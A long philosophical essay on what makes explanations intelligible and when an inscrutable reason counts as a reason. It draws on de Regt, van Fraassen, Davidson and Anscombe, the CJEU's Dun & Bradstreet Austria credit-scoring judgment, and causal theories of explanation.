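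The contrast may be too simple. *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* (Steele, 2025) reports that historians still disagree about whether the Babylonians had theories or merely fitted numbers to observations. Rochberg (2018) finds that their predictive schemes do not clearly refer to things that exist, but that the astronomers were using modelling to investigate the behaviour of the heavens. Toulmin's argument depends only on the first finding, because a scheme can give the right date without any claim about what is moving.

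### Deutsch's oracle

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), imagined an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but gives no explanations. Engineers could ask it whether a new spaceship would fly, and it might tell them that the ship would explode at take-off. They would have to work out for themselves why, and what to change. Deutsch pointed out that we already have something like this oracle, since the physical world gives the correct result of any experiment we perform. The oracle would save the cost of the experiments, but we would still need theories.

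Trying every possible change is rarely practical. If a ship has 20 parts and each part comes in ten versions, there are 10²⁰ designs, and asking the oracle about all of them at a million questions a second would take more than three million years. Someone who understood the explosion might need only a handful of questions. A user could instead ask the oracle to predict the report that a team of engineers would write after studying the problem for ten years, but that report would help only if somebody could understand it.

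In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposed that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A different goddess with a different grievance would account for winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. There would be no such seasons without the tilt, which also means that the northern and southern seasons must be opposite.

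If a good explanation must be hard to vary, the adding box's table is a poor one, because anyone can change one line without affecting the other 9,999. "It adds" can't be changed piece by piece like this, and neither can the wiring diagram. But the shopkeeper can't read the wiring diagram. An account can therefore be hard to vary and still be unintelligible to some readers, because intelligibility depends on the reader as well as the account.

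### Seeing what follows

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks 2003) proposed a general criterion for intelligibility. As worded in de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory T is intelligible for scientists in a context C if, using one or more of its representations, they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The criterion states only a sufficient condition, which leaves room for theories to be intelligible in other ways, as a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out.

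De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. So he keeps predictive accuracy as a requirement and adds intelligibility.

The kinetic theory of gases shows how the criterion works. It treats a gas as a huge number of tiny particles bouncing off the walls of their container. The pressure is the combined effect of these collisions, and the temperature is proportional to the particles' average energy of motion. If someone heats a sealed metal can, the particles inside speed up. The Physics Classroom's *Explaining Ideal Gas Behavior* attributes the resulting rise in pressure to the particles hitting the walls harder and more often. Anyone who can picture this knows, without calculating anything, that the pressure will go up.

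The exact calculation follows the same two steps. A particle of mass *m* flying back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart gives a wall a push of 2*mv* at each hit and comes back to it every 2*L*/*v* seconds. The average force on the wall is therefore

2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*.

One *v* comes from the strength of the blows and the other from their frequency. If the absolute temperature doubles from 300 to 600 kelvin, typical speeds rise by a factor of about 1.41. The blows are then 1.41 times as strong and 1.41 times as frequent, which doubles the pressure.

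The picture of a gas as moving particles also explains cases beyond the one used to introduce it. When a cyclist pushes in the piston of a pump, the particles bounce off the advancing piston faster than they arrived, so the air gets hotter. A reader could not infer this from a table of pressures for a sealed can, however accurate.

An intelligible theory can still get the numbers wrong. Physicists had found that warming air by one degree takes 1.421 times as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume. According to *Understanding Physics* (2021), August Krönig used the kinetic theory in 1856 to calculate a ratio of 1.67, assuming that the particles only move from place to place. Rudolf Clausius then allowed for motion inside the particles too, which led to a value of 1.40. In the modern version, a particle that can move in *f* independent ways gives a ratio of (*f* + 2)/*f*, which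 is 5/3 for three directions of movement and 7/5 when two kinds of rotation are added. Someone who pictures where the heat goes can see in advance that rotation will lower the ratio, because some of the heat goes into spinning the particles and so warming the gas takes more heat.

### A skill, not a feeling

De Regt describes the sign of intelligibility as having a "feeling" for a theory's consequences, by which he means a skill, like a mechanic's feel for engines. A theory of gases is not intelligible to someone who feels sure that heating a sealed can will lower the pressure inside. Because the criterion requires people to get the consequences right, it is less vulnerable to critics such as the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argue that the sense of understanding is unreliable.

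Newman (2015), in *Theoretical Understanding in Science*, also ties understanding a theory to being able to use it, and notes that exams are meant to test this. He counts a student's understanding as very shallow if the student knows only that a prism splits light because different wavelengths travel at different speeds in glass. A student who understands geometric optics can use it to solve new problems.

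Researchers in machine learning often use a related standard called *simulatability*, the degree to which a person can work out a system's output from an account of it. Like intelligibility, it concerns what a person can do, but the two standards can give different results. The adding box's table scores perfectly on simulatability. But the table's owner would have to compare thousands of pairs of lines to learn that turning one dial up by three and the other down by three leaves the display the same, wherever the dials started. A shopkeeper who knows that the box adds can tell this at once. A person can also use the kinetic theory to tell which way the pressure will go even if they could not calculate its value.

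An account can also be short, complete and true without letting a person see its consequences. *MUDdy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2015) discusses a model in which termites clear a landscape of wood chips by following simple rules. Each termite walks at random until it meets a chip. It then picks up the chip, or puts down the one it is already carrying, and starts walking again. Wilkenfeld, following earlier work with Jennifer Hellmann, holds that no amount of information about the termites lets a person see how the ground gets cleared, and that this takes watching them or running a simulation.

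In the termite model, a termite puts a wood chip down only where it has met another chip, so it never starts a heap on empty ground, but it can remove the last chip from a small heap. Heaps therefore tend to become fewer and larger. The rules alone do not make this obvious, but anyone who notices that heaps can disappear and that new ones never start can see roughly what will happen without a simulation. Noticing this makes the model intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

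### Newton's unintelligible force

According to Newton's theory, the Sun attracts the planets across empty space with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called this attraction unintelligible. He held that one body can move another only by contact, so a planet circling the Sun with nothing pushing it would require a miracle. He thought instead that a whirling fluid carried the planets around.

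Newton had similar doubts. *Understanding Physics* quotes a 1693 letter in which he told the clergyman Richard Bentley that matter acting on distant matter through a vacuum was "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. But he still used his theory of gravity. In a passage that Bas van Fraassen quotes in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image* (1980), Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity and said it was enough that gravity existed and followed his laws.

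Newton's theory made successful predictions. Edmond Halley used it to forecast that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and French astronomers later calculated that Jupiter and Saturn would delay it until about April 1759. The comet passed closest to the Sun that March. It also orbits in the opposite direction to the planets, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a fluid sweeps everything round the Sun in one direction.

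Some later physicists stopped asking for a mechanism. By the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Weber's theory of electricity, which was popular in Germany, simply assumed action at a distance. British physicists were still looking for mechanisms in electromagnetism, and Lord Kelvin said that he understood a thing when he could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory made that standard hard to keep. Wolfgang Pauli expected physicists to find the new concepts easy to visualise once they had got used to them.

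De Regt and Dieks would expect this history, since they hold that the theories that meet their criterion can change over time. But it also shows that "unintelligible" has two meanings. Leibniz could follow Newton's theory well enough to argue with it, so it was probably already intelligible to him in de Regt and Dieks's sense. He objected because he could not see how such a force was possible. The main change after Newton was in what physicists would accept without further explanation.

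The history also counts against requiring theories to be intelligible. If the physicists of 1700 had rejected every theory that failed Leibniz's standard, they would have lost their best one. And if physicists set the standard aside whenever a theory predicts well enough, it is hard to see what it adds to prediction. The philosopher Stephen Grimm accepts something close to this conclusion, arguing that for physics it is "understanding enough" to grasp how changing one thing changes another, with no picture of the underlying process.

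*Understanding Physics* replies that physicists' getting used to a theory is a fact about their psychology, and that progress on gravity eventually came from Einstein, who was not satisfied with grasping structure. In 1905 Einstein was troubled by how physicists explained the current produced when a magnet and a piece of metal move relative to each other. The current depends only on their relative motion, but physicists attributed it to an electric field if the magnet moved and to a magnetic field if the metal moved. Both explanations gave correct predictions, but his dissatisfaction with them led to special relativity. The same kind of thinking later led him to general relativity, in which changes in gravity spread at the speed of light instead of acting instantly across space. Leibniz was therefore partly right to be suspicious of Newton's force, although he was wrong about the fluid.

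Van Fraassen agrees that searching for explanations has often helped scientists, but he thinks it did so by producing theories that were simpler, more unified and more likely to fit the observations. In his view, explanatory power gives scientists a reason to use a theory but no extra reason to believe it is true.

The harder problem for de Regt is that his criterion may be too easy to satisfy. He too compares a theory with an oracle, and argues that scientists want to grasp how a theory arrives at its predictions, which an oracle doesn't reveal. But they can grasp this without understanding how the system that the theory describes works. *Understanding Physics* objects that a skilled physicist may have a perfect feel for the consequences of textbook quantum mechanics without knowing what quantum systems are made of or what happens in a measurement. Similarly, the shopkeeper finds "It adds"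 perfectly intelligible without knowing what happens inside the sealed adding box.

### Explanations for somebody

De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) emphasise that understanding always involves someone who understands. If an explanation must produce understanding, it must be an explanation for somebody, much as a reason for action must be a reason for somebody.

Van Fraassen made this part of the logic of explanation. In his theory, a why-question consists of the fact in question, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than a pear. An answer must favour the fact over the alternatives the questioner has in mind and be relevant in the way the questioner wants.

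Van Fraassen applied this to the problem of the flagpole and its shadow with a story about a nobleman who built a tower tall enough for its shadow to reach, each evening, the terrace where he once declared his love. According to van Fraassen, an answer to a guest who asks why the tower is so tall can mention the shadow. De Regt likewise accepts that shadows explain heights in some contexts. The obvious response is that the nobleman's plan for the shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height.

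Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon found a more general weakness in van Fraassen's theory, which puts no limits on the relation of relevance. An astrologer could choose "astral influence" as the relation and explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the planets at his birth. A theory of explanation should settle which kinds of relevance are acceptable.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep the audience but require that an explanation convey real dependence, usually causal. In their main example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Their model of the case has three possible causes. Alice was in Rome or not (A), it was sunny there or not (B), and she went to a tanning salon or not (C). She is tanned if

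(A and B) or C.

A simple test counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she went to Rome. Her trip passes the test only if she went, it was sunny there and she did not go to a tanning salon. These three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and five of them are consistent with her tan. If Bob takes her reply to mean that she would not have tanned without the trip, only one is left, so he also learns about the sun and the salon. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same reply is a poor explanation because it leaves him as puzzled as before.

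An explanation must give causes as well as information. In Salmon's example, learning that a man takes birth control pills may make it less surprising that he does not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Harding and colleagues hold that the audience affects which causes are worth mentioning, but not what depends on what.

People also want explanations for different purposes. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) distinguishes three groups of people concerned with an automated system such as face recognition. A person the system has identified needs to know which differences in appearance or lighting would have changed the result. The operator needs to know what the system is for and when it works well enough to use. The engineer, who may have to repair or adapt the system, needs to know how it works internally.

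People with different needs require different kinds of faithfulness from an explanation. Zhou and Danks use the function *x*² − *y*² to show that a person can know how a system's outputs depend on its inputs without knowing how the system computes them. Given 7 and 3, a machine might subtract 9 from 49 or multiply 7 − 3 by 7 + 3, and the result is 40 either way. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which method the machine uses, but someone who can change only the inputs doesn't.

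Zhou and Danks reject a common argument that making a model intelligible must reduce its accuracy. The argument is that intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best intelligible model can at most equal the accuracy of the best model overall. They reject it because it assumes that models can be sorted into intelligible and unintelligible ones without asking who will use them and for what. They also accept that a false statement can sometimes make a system more intelligible, for instance a simplification that is wrong only in conditions the operator never meets.

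### Is intelligibility subjective?

Even if intelligibility depends on the audience and falsehoods can increase it, the criteria for it require more than satisfying the person who asked. Whether Bob can work out that Rome was sunny, or a student can predict what the pressure in the can will do, does not depend on what either thinks of the explanation. Zhou and Danks likewise distinguish whether a system is intelligible to people with certain goals from whether those people believe it is.

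Theories that people can use skilfully but that misdescribe the world are harder to deal with. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that understanding depends on whether a theory is intelligible, not on whether it is true. He has good examples. Economists learn about markets from models in which everyone is perfectly rational, and Newton seems to have understood the tides even though physicists have since replaced his theory of gravity.

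Wilkenfeld tests this position on the planets' occasional backward movement across the sky. Ptolemy explained it by smaller circles that the planets follow as they travel round the Earth. Copernicus explained it by the Earth's motion. When the Earth overtakes Mars, for example, Mars appears to move backwards. According to Wilkenfeld, Copernicus's predictions were at first less accurate than those of Ptolemy's followers, who also knew how to work their system. De Regt would therefore have to conclude that Ptolemy's followers understood the backward movement better than the Copernicans did. He and Victor Gijsbers accepted this conclusion.

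Wilkenfeld also imagines a world in which people foretell the future from animals' livers, using a detailed theory about the gods, and are right every time by pure chance. De Regt and Gijsbers replied that such a theory would fail anyone who tried to use it to change things. Wilkenfeld answers that people could succeed at this by luck too. A theory could pass any number of practical tests by accident, and the people who use it would still seem to be missing something.

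Wilkenfeld's solution is to treat accuracy and intelligibility as separate merits of a person's understanding. By accuracy he means that the person's picture resembles the world, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness than to predictive accuracy. The Ptolemaic astronomer does well on intelligibility but has the wrong picture. A being that knows every fact but can draw no inferences is the opposite case. Christoph Kelp thinks it would understand everything, while Wilkenfeld thinks it would understand better if it could also use its knowledge.

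How much people care about ease of use and accuracy depends on their purpose. A bridge-builder mostly needs a theory that is easy to work with, and a physics textbook writer mostly needs one that is accurate. But if the bridge-builder's theory is wrong, their understanding is still defective, even if the bridge stands. This view answers the charge of subjectivity fairly well, because only ease of use depends on the audience. It also means giving up the claim that intelligibility is all an explanation needs beyond correct predictions. Wilkenfeld admits he has no general rule for trading one merit against the other. An astronomer choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus in 1543 would have had a further difficulty, because nobody could yet check which theory was right.

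## Why an inscrutable reason is said to be no reason

An *inscrutable reason* is one that somebody says exists but that nobody concerned can state or assess. For example, a company might turn a customer away, and its staff might be able to tell her only that the computer had its reasons. Someone who wants explanations to be intelligible may reply that an inscrutable reason is no reason at all.

The slogan "an inscrutable reason is no reason" is hard to judge because "reason" has several uses. The reason why a bridge fell is whatever explains its fall. Someone's reason for crossing a bridge is whatever made crossing it seem worthwhile to them. A good reason for closing a bridge is something that justifies closing it. The slogan means something different for each use, and each version needs its own argument.

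### Explaining what happened

The argument about explanation is the simplest:

1. An account explains why something behaved in one way and not another only if it makes the other ways less likely.
2. "It had its reasons", with no content given, does not make the other ways less likely.
3. So "it had its reasons" does not explain why something behaved in one way and not another.

Premise 1 is weaker than Hempel and Oppenheim's standard because it does not require the account to make the behaviour certain, or even probable. Untreated syphilis meets Premise 1's requirement as an explanation of paresis because it makes paresis more likely, though still improbable.

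A chess example supports premise 2 by comparing a reason that has content with one that has none. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* takes the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating a chess computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. If the computer has 30 legal moves and one is checkmate, anyone who follows this advice will expect the checkmate. Someone told only that the computer has its reasons can do no better than give all 30 moves equal probability. They then need log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits of information, to identify the move, the same as someone told nothing.

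Premise 2 needs a small correction, since "she had her reasons" does rule out accidents. If a guest knocks over a vase and we learn that she had her reasons, we know she didn't trip. The phrase can also support a forecast when we know something else about the person. An opponent who hears that a chess master had her reasons for giving up a rook should be wary of taking it. But that forecast is based on the master's record, and it would be the same whichever piece she had given up. We learn from the phrase that the act was deliberate, but not why she chose it over other deliberate acts.

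A reason needs only a little content to begin explaining a decision. "It was something about your address" begins to explain a refusal because it suggests that the same customer at a different address might have received a different answer. A well-known experiment with a photocopier queue seemed to show that people can accept an empty reason as readily as a real one, but their acceptance doesn't give the reason any content.

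### Acting for a reason

The claim about action concerns a particular kind of understanding, the kind we have when we know what somebody was up to:

1. To understand an act as done for a reason, one has to see what the person took to count in its favour.
2. Nobody can see an inscrutable reason as counting in favour of an act.
3. So an inscrutable reason does not let anybody understand an act as done for a reason.

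When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that a reason could not be a cause. They held that giving a reason means redescribing an act so that it fits a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this but argued that they must also be causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains Davidson's view that a person's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind, and that the two together cause the act.

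Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch, which lights the room and also alerts a burglar. He wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, which explains why he turned it on. He alerted the burglar with the same movement, but this desire and belief gave him no reason to do that, because he didn't know a burglar was there and saw nothing attractive in alerting one.

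Davidson appealed to causes because a person can have a reason for an act and perform it without acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise would help, but take up running only because a friend asked him to. His wish to lose weight would make sense of the running, but it isn't why he runs. Davidson saw no better account of the "because" in "he runs because he wants to lose weight" than a causal one.

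Davidson also saw that causing an act is not enough to make something a reason for it. Speaks quotes a case from Davidson's later work in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His want and belief cause the movement that they would have made sense of, but he does not let go for a reason. Davidson's theory therefore needs the attitude and belief to cause the act "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' version. The right way presumably involves the climber acting on what makes letting go attractive to him. A brain state that nobody could interpret might also make his hand open, but it would not be his reason for opening it.

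Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the best-known example of a want that seems to lack any such point. Somebody says they want a saucer of mud. Asked what for, they reply that they just want it. Anscombe thought this made no sense until the person could say what was desirable about having the mud. In a passage quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she writes that our concept of wanting requires "that a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". The person may be wrong that the mud has the good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good.

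Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, describes the structure of her argument. One can keep asking "why do you want that?", but the questions must end in an answer that shows the thing to be desirable, after which asking again is pointless or impossible. The person might want to spread the mud on their arm because it soothes an insect bite. Hardly anyone would then ask why they wanted their arm to stop itching. "I just want it" also ends the questions, but only because the person has nothing more to say.

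Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, replies that Anscombe confused two ways of failing to understand a want. We may not know what the person wants. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank, and "I want a saucer of mud" has no usual meaning. Or we may know what they want but be unable to see why anybody would want it. If they ask us to bring a saucer of mud and put it in their hands, we find the request weird precisely because we understand it. Lenman is probably right that a weird want is not nonsense, but he accepts that it is baffling in the sense of having no visible point, which is the only sense premise 1 needs.

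Warren Quinn's example avoids the problem of vague wants. A man is in a peculiar state that makes him turn on any radio within reach. He doesn't do it to hear music or news, or to bring about anything else. One could predict his behaviour very well by looking for radios that are off. An account of his state rules out his walking past a radio that is off, so it passes the test that "it had its reasons" fails. But it doesn't show what he sees in turning radios on, and apparently he sees nothing in it.

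Quinn used the radio man to argue that wants give people reasons only if they also judge something to be good. Lenman thinks the man has no reason because he lacks other wants, not because he lacks a judgement of value. Someone who turns on a radio because he enjoys music, expects to regret a life without pleasure and would like his friends to find him good company has a network of wants, and in Lenman's view reasons come from such networks. This disagreement about where value comes from doesn't affect the argument about inscrutable reasons, since on either view the bare urge to turn on radios does not make the man's behaviour understandable as something he did for a reason.

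People sometimes don't understand why they did something. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell, 2018) discusses a man called Dave, who was walking home one night when he saw a car coming and knelt in the road in front of it. The driver stopped in time and asked what he was doing, but Dave could not tell him. He did not remember being depressed or even sad, and some 25 years later he still didn't understand why he had done it. He said, though, that kneeling there had seemed to make perfect sense at the time.

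Boswell uses the case to argue that a person acts for a reason only if the act is intelligible to that person. This is stricter than premise 1. Suppose a therapist later discovered that a repressed fear of disappointing his father had made Dave kneel, as a kind of plea for forgiveness. The fear would explain the act, and the therapist could make sense of it. But Boswell would deny that the fear was Dave's own reason, because Dave had no access to it when he knelt.

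Dave's memory that the act seemed right also raises a difficulty for Anscombe, which Boswell takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. If seeing an act as good were enough to make it intelligible, Dave's act should have been intelligible to him. Boswell answers that the person must see the act as good in some specific way, such as kind, funny or restful. Dave's bare sense that kneeling was the thing to do doesn't specify what was good about it, just as an observer who says "it had its reasons" doesn't specify what the reasons were.

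Dave's act and the radio man's habit still have explanations. Something in each man's brain caused his behaviour, and a neurologist might one day identify it.

### Justifying a decision to somebody

When a decision affects another person, the argument is about what that person can check:

1. A decision-maker justifies a decision to the person it affects only if that person, or somebody who can check it for them, is able to assess the grounds.
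2. Nobody can assess grounds that nobody can state.
3. So a decision-maker cannot justify a decision to the person it affects by grounds that nobody can state.

A justification is addressed to someone. A judge who tosses a coin may correctly convict a guilty man, but the judge has not justified the verdict to him or to anyone else.

Public officials in many countries have a legal duty to give reasons. Mashaw (2012) describes reason-giving as a common and important feature of administrative law in the European Union and the United States. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration. Following a 1943 Supreme Court decision, American courts judge an agency's order by the grounds the agency gave for it, so its lawyers cannot later defend the order on better grounds. If the agency did not state its grounds, a court applying this rule has nothing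 to review.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers some of the many automated decisions that private companies make. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, concerns an Austrian woman, CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked. The firm said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the firm told her nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

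CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert said this included the data the firm had used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the regulation required.

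The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, while the German and English words can suggest that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. It treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that people have a right to contest decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them, and that they cannot use this right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form.

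The court said explicitly that a company does not meet its duty if it only hands over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describes every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In its press release of the same day, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court mentioned only an algorithm, but the judgment covers both. The court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. In a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

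A made-up scoring rule shows why that could be useful. Suppose a firm requires 60 points and gives an applicant 40 for various facts about her, plus five for each year at her present address. She has three years on record, so the firm refuses her with a score of 40 + 5 × 3 = 55. If the firm tells her that one more year at the address would have been enough, she needs no mathematics to point out that she has lived there for four, or to object that moving house three years ago is poor evidence that she won't pay 10 euros a month.

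Such information describes only how outputs depend on inputs, so on its own it shows behavioural faithfulness at most. The phrase "actually applied" requires something closer to explanatory faithfulness, and the case shows why. "We gave your data equal weight" is easy to follow, but the Vienna court found signs that it was untrue. The information CK received indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice held that if the two results differed, the firm would have to explain the difference.

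The judgment goes further than the argument above. A formula is not inscrutable, since an expert can state and assess it, but the court found that giving the person concerned a formula is not enough. The court was less demanding about trade secrets. A firm that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, though a country may not exclude access as a general rule. The court or authority may therefore do part of the checking in those cases. The court was interpreting one regulation, so its judgment cannot prove a philosophical thesis about justification, but its main step is close to premise 1. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment and credit scoring.

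Neither the judgment nor the argument requires a full account of how a decision was produced. Nobody could give one for a human judge, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same class as large neural networks, whose workings nobody can follow. We still assess a lenient sentence by asking whether the judge believed that the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that such explanations are often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, provided they fit what the system does. He would sometimes accept one that doesn't match the steps by which the network computes its answer. Accepting such an explanation is risky in a case like CK's, where the person needs to know whether the firm applied the principles it describes.

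A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports the law professor Adrian Vermeule's view that agencies sometimes have to act when nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. In such cases, he writes, "reasons run out and a relentless demand for further reason-giving becomes pathological". This is a fair warning to courts, but it doesn't count against premise 1. If an agency says that it had to choose a figure by a certain date, and that the evidence did not favour any figure within a certain range, others can assess those grounds. They might find that more evidence was available, or that the date could have been later.

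### Reasons that nobody has found

The most direct objection is that a reason can exist without anybody's being able to grasp it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the name "principle of sufficient reason" to the view that every fact has a reason, and Baruch Spinoza had relied on the idea before him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* introduces it with a market trader who asks one customer for five dollars a pound for cucumbers, the next for one dollar and the next for ten. Most people would assume that there was some reason for the difference. The principle extends this assumption to everything:

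∀x ∃y R(y, x),

where R(y, x) means that y is a sufficient reason for x. No person appears in the formula, so it can hold even if nobody ever finds out what y is.

The principle is controversial. Attempts to prove it have mostly failed, and it faces an old difficulty. Anyone who keeps asking for the reason behind each reason must reach a fact that has no reason, reach a fact that explains itself, or go on for ever. But the objection does not depend on the whole principle. It requires only one reason that existed before anybody knew it, and eclipses had causes long before astronomers worked them out. Many philosophers therefore hold that explanations exist whether or not anyone can follow them. The slogan is false if it means that inscrutable reasons do not exist.

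This objection does not defeat the argument about explanation, which concludes only that "it had its reasons" fails to explain. The principle guarantees a reason for the trader's three prices, but it would also have guaranteed one if she had charged everybody five dollars. Because it applies to any set of prices, it cannot help anyone understand why she charged these. Spinoza, who thought that everything could be explained, would not have wanted to use the principle that way. He treated an unknown reason as something to look for, and complained that people who trace a strange event to a familiar one stop asking questions, as if the familiar event needed no explanation.

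The argument about action still holds too. In the principle of sufficient reason, "reason" covers causes of every kind, including the state that makes the radio man reach for the switch. Having this state does not show that he sees any point in what he does.

Appeals to God's unknown reasons are a harder case, because God is supposed to understand those reasons perfectly well. In the Bible, Job loses his children and his health, and nobody tells him why. Some religious philosophers argue that if God knows vastly more than people do, people should expect to miss many of his reasons, so their failure to see one is poor evidence that there is none. If they are right, Job's losses could have a reason intelligible only to God. Job could believe this without understanding what happened to him. The belief would not explain why he fell ill, since he could also have held it if he had stayed healthy.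 It is meant to answer someone who infers from the suffering that no good God exists.

God's reasons might make Job's losses right without justifying them to Job, who cannot assess those reasons. A believer will probably reply that Job has other grounds for trusting God. People could defend their trust in much more ordinary authorities the same way.

### Trusting what we cannot follow

Patients act on the advice of doctors whose reasoning they could not repeat, and most people who rely on a thermometer could not say exactly how it works. It would be foolish to ignore the doctor or the thermometer for that reason. If an instrument has given the right result in 98 of 100 careful tests, that record is a good reason to believe its next result under similar conditions.

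Suppose a chess program that almost never loses recommends a move that baffles every grandmaster. Its record is excellent evidence that the move is good, but the grandmasters would have had the same evidence for any other move it recommended, and they still want to know what is good about this one. The example therefore does not weaken the argument about explanation. It does not weaken the argument about action either. A player who follows the program wants to win and believes that the program is reliable, so anyone can understand why she plays the move, even though no one can see what it achieves.

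The argument about justification holds only in a narrower form. Premise 1 requires grounds that somebody can assess, and a record of reliability can provide them even when the source's workings remain obscure. A doctor need not be able to state the grounds of every thermometer reading, because the thermometer's record is itself a ground that people can state and assess. The doctor can cite that record to a patient, who can ask for a second reading or a different instrument.

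A record of accuracy justifies less in a decision like the one about CK. Suppose that of every 100 people a scoring system marks as unlikely to pay, 90 fail to pay. A phone company might reasonably adopt the system on that basis, and could cite the figure to defend its general policy to the public. But the system also turns away ten people who would have paid, and its record doesn't distinguish them from the other 90. If one of the ten was refused because the company had the wrong address for her, the figure would not help her find the mistake.

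## The view that an explanation must give the real causes

If a phone company refuses a customer because its records contain the wrong address for her, the wrong address explains the refusal, even if neither she nor the company ever finds the mistake. Some philosophers think that explanation in general works this way, and that a good explanation reports what produces the behaviour. It does not have to predict anything or be easy to follow, and neither merit makes up for getting the causes wrong. They answer the puzzle of the flagpole by pointing out that its height causes the length of its shadow, not the other way round.

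### Marks and collisions

Wesley Salmon developed this view in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward judged the book to be the most interesting general treatment of scientific explanation since Hempel's.

Salmon held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into a network of causal processes and interactions. A causal process can carry a mark from one place to another. Suppose a rotating lamp in the middle of a round room casts a white spot that moves along the wall. If someone holds red glass against the wall, the spot turns red only while it crosses the glass. If they put the glass over the lamp, the light is red all the way to the wall. The light travelling from the lamp can carry a mark, so it is a causal process, but the moving spot is not. An interaction occurs when two processes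 meet and change each other, as when two billiard balls collide.

In 1995 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used billiards to show what Salmon's account leaves out. A cue strikes the white ball and leaves some blue chalk on it. The white ball carries both chalk and momentum into a second ball, which picks up some of each and rolls into a pocket. Salmon's account correctly picks out the balls and the collision, but it does not show that the second ball went into the pocket because of the momentum and not the chalk.

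### Setting one factor differently

Woodward set out his own theory in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He deals with the chalk by asking what would have happened if one factor had been different. If someone had wiped the chalk off the white ball before the collision, the second ball would still have gone in. If the white ball had been moving at a tenth of its speed, the second ball might have stopped short.

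X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must fix the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must also affect Y only through X and be independent of Y's other causes.

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, describes a nerve cell, C, that sends signals to two others, A and B, which have no influence on each other. A model might predict A's activity very well from B's. But silencing B alone would not change A's activity, whereas silencing C would affect both A and B. So C's activity, rather than B's, explains A's.

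Unlike Hempel, Woodward does not require an explanation to use exceptionless laws. A spring pulls back twice as hard when it is stretched twice as far, until it is stretched so much that it deforms. The rule can still explain the pull at shorter lengths, because it holds there when someone changes the length.

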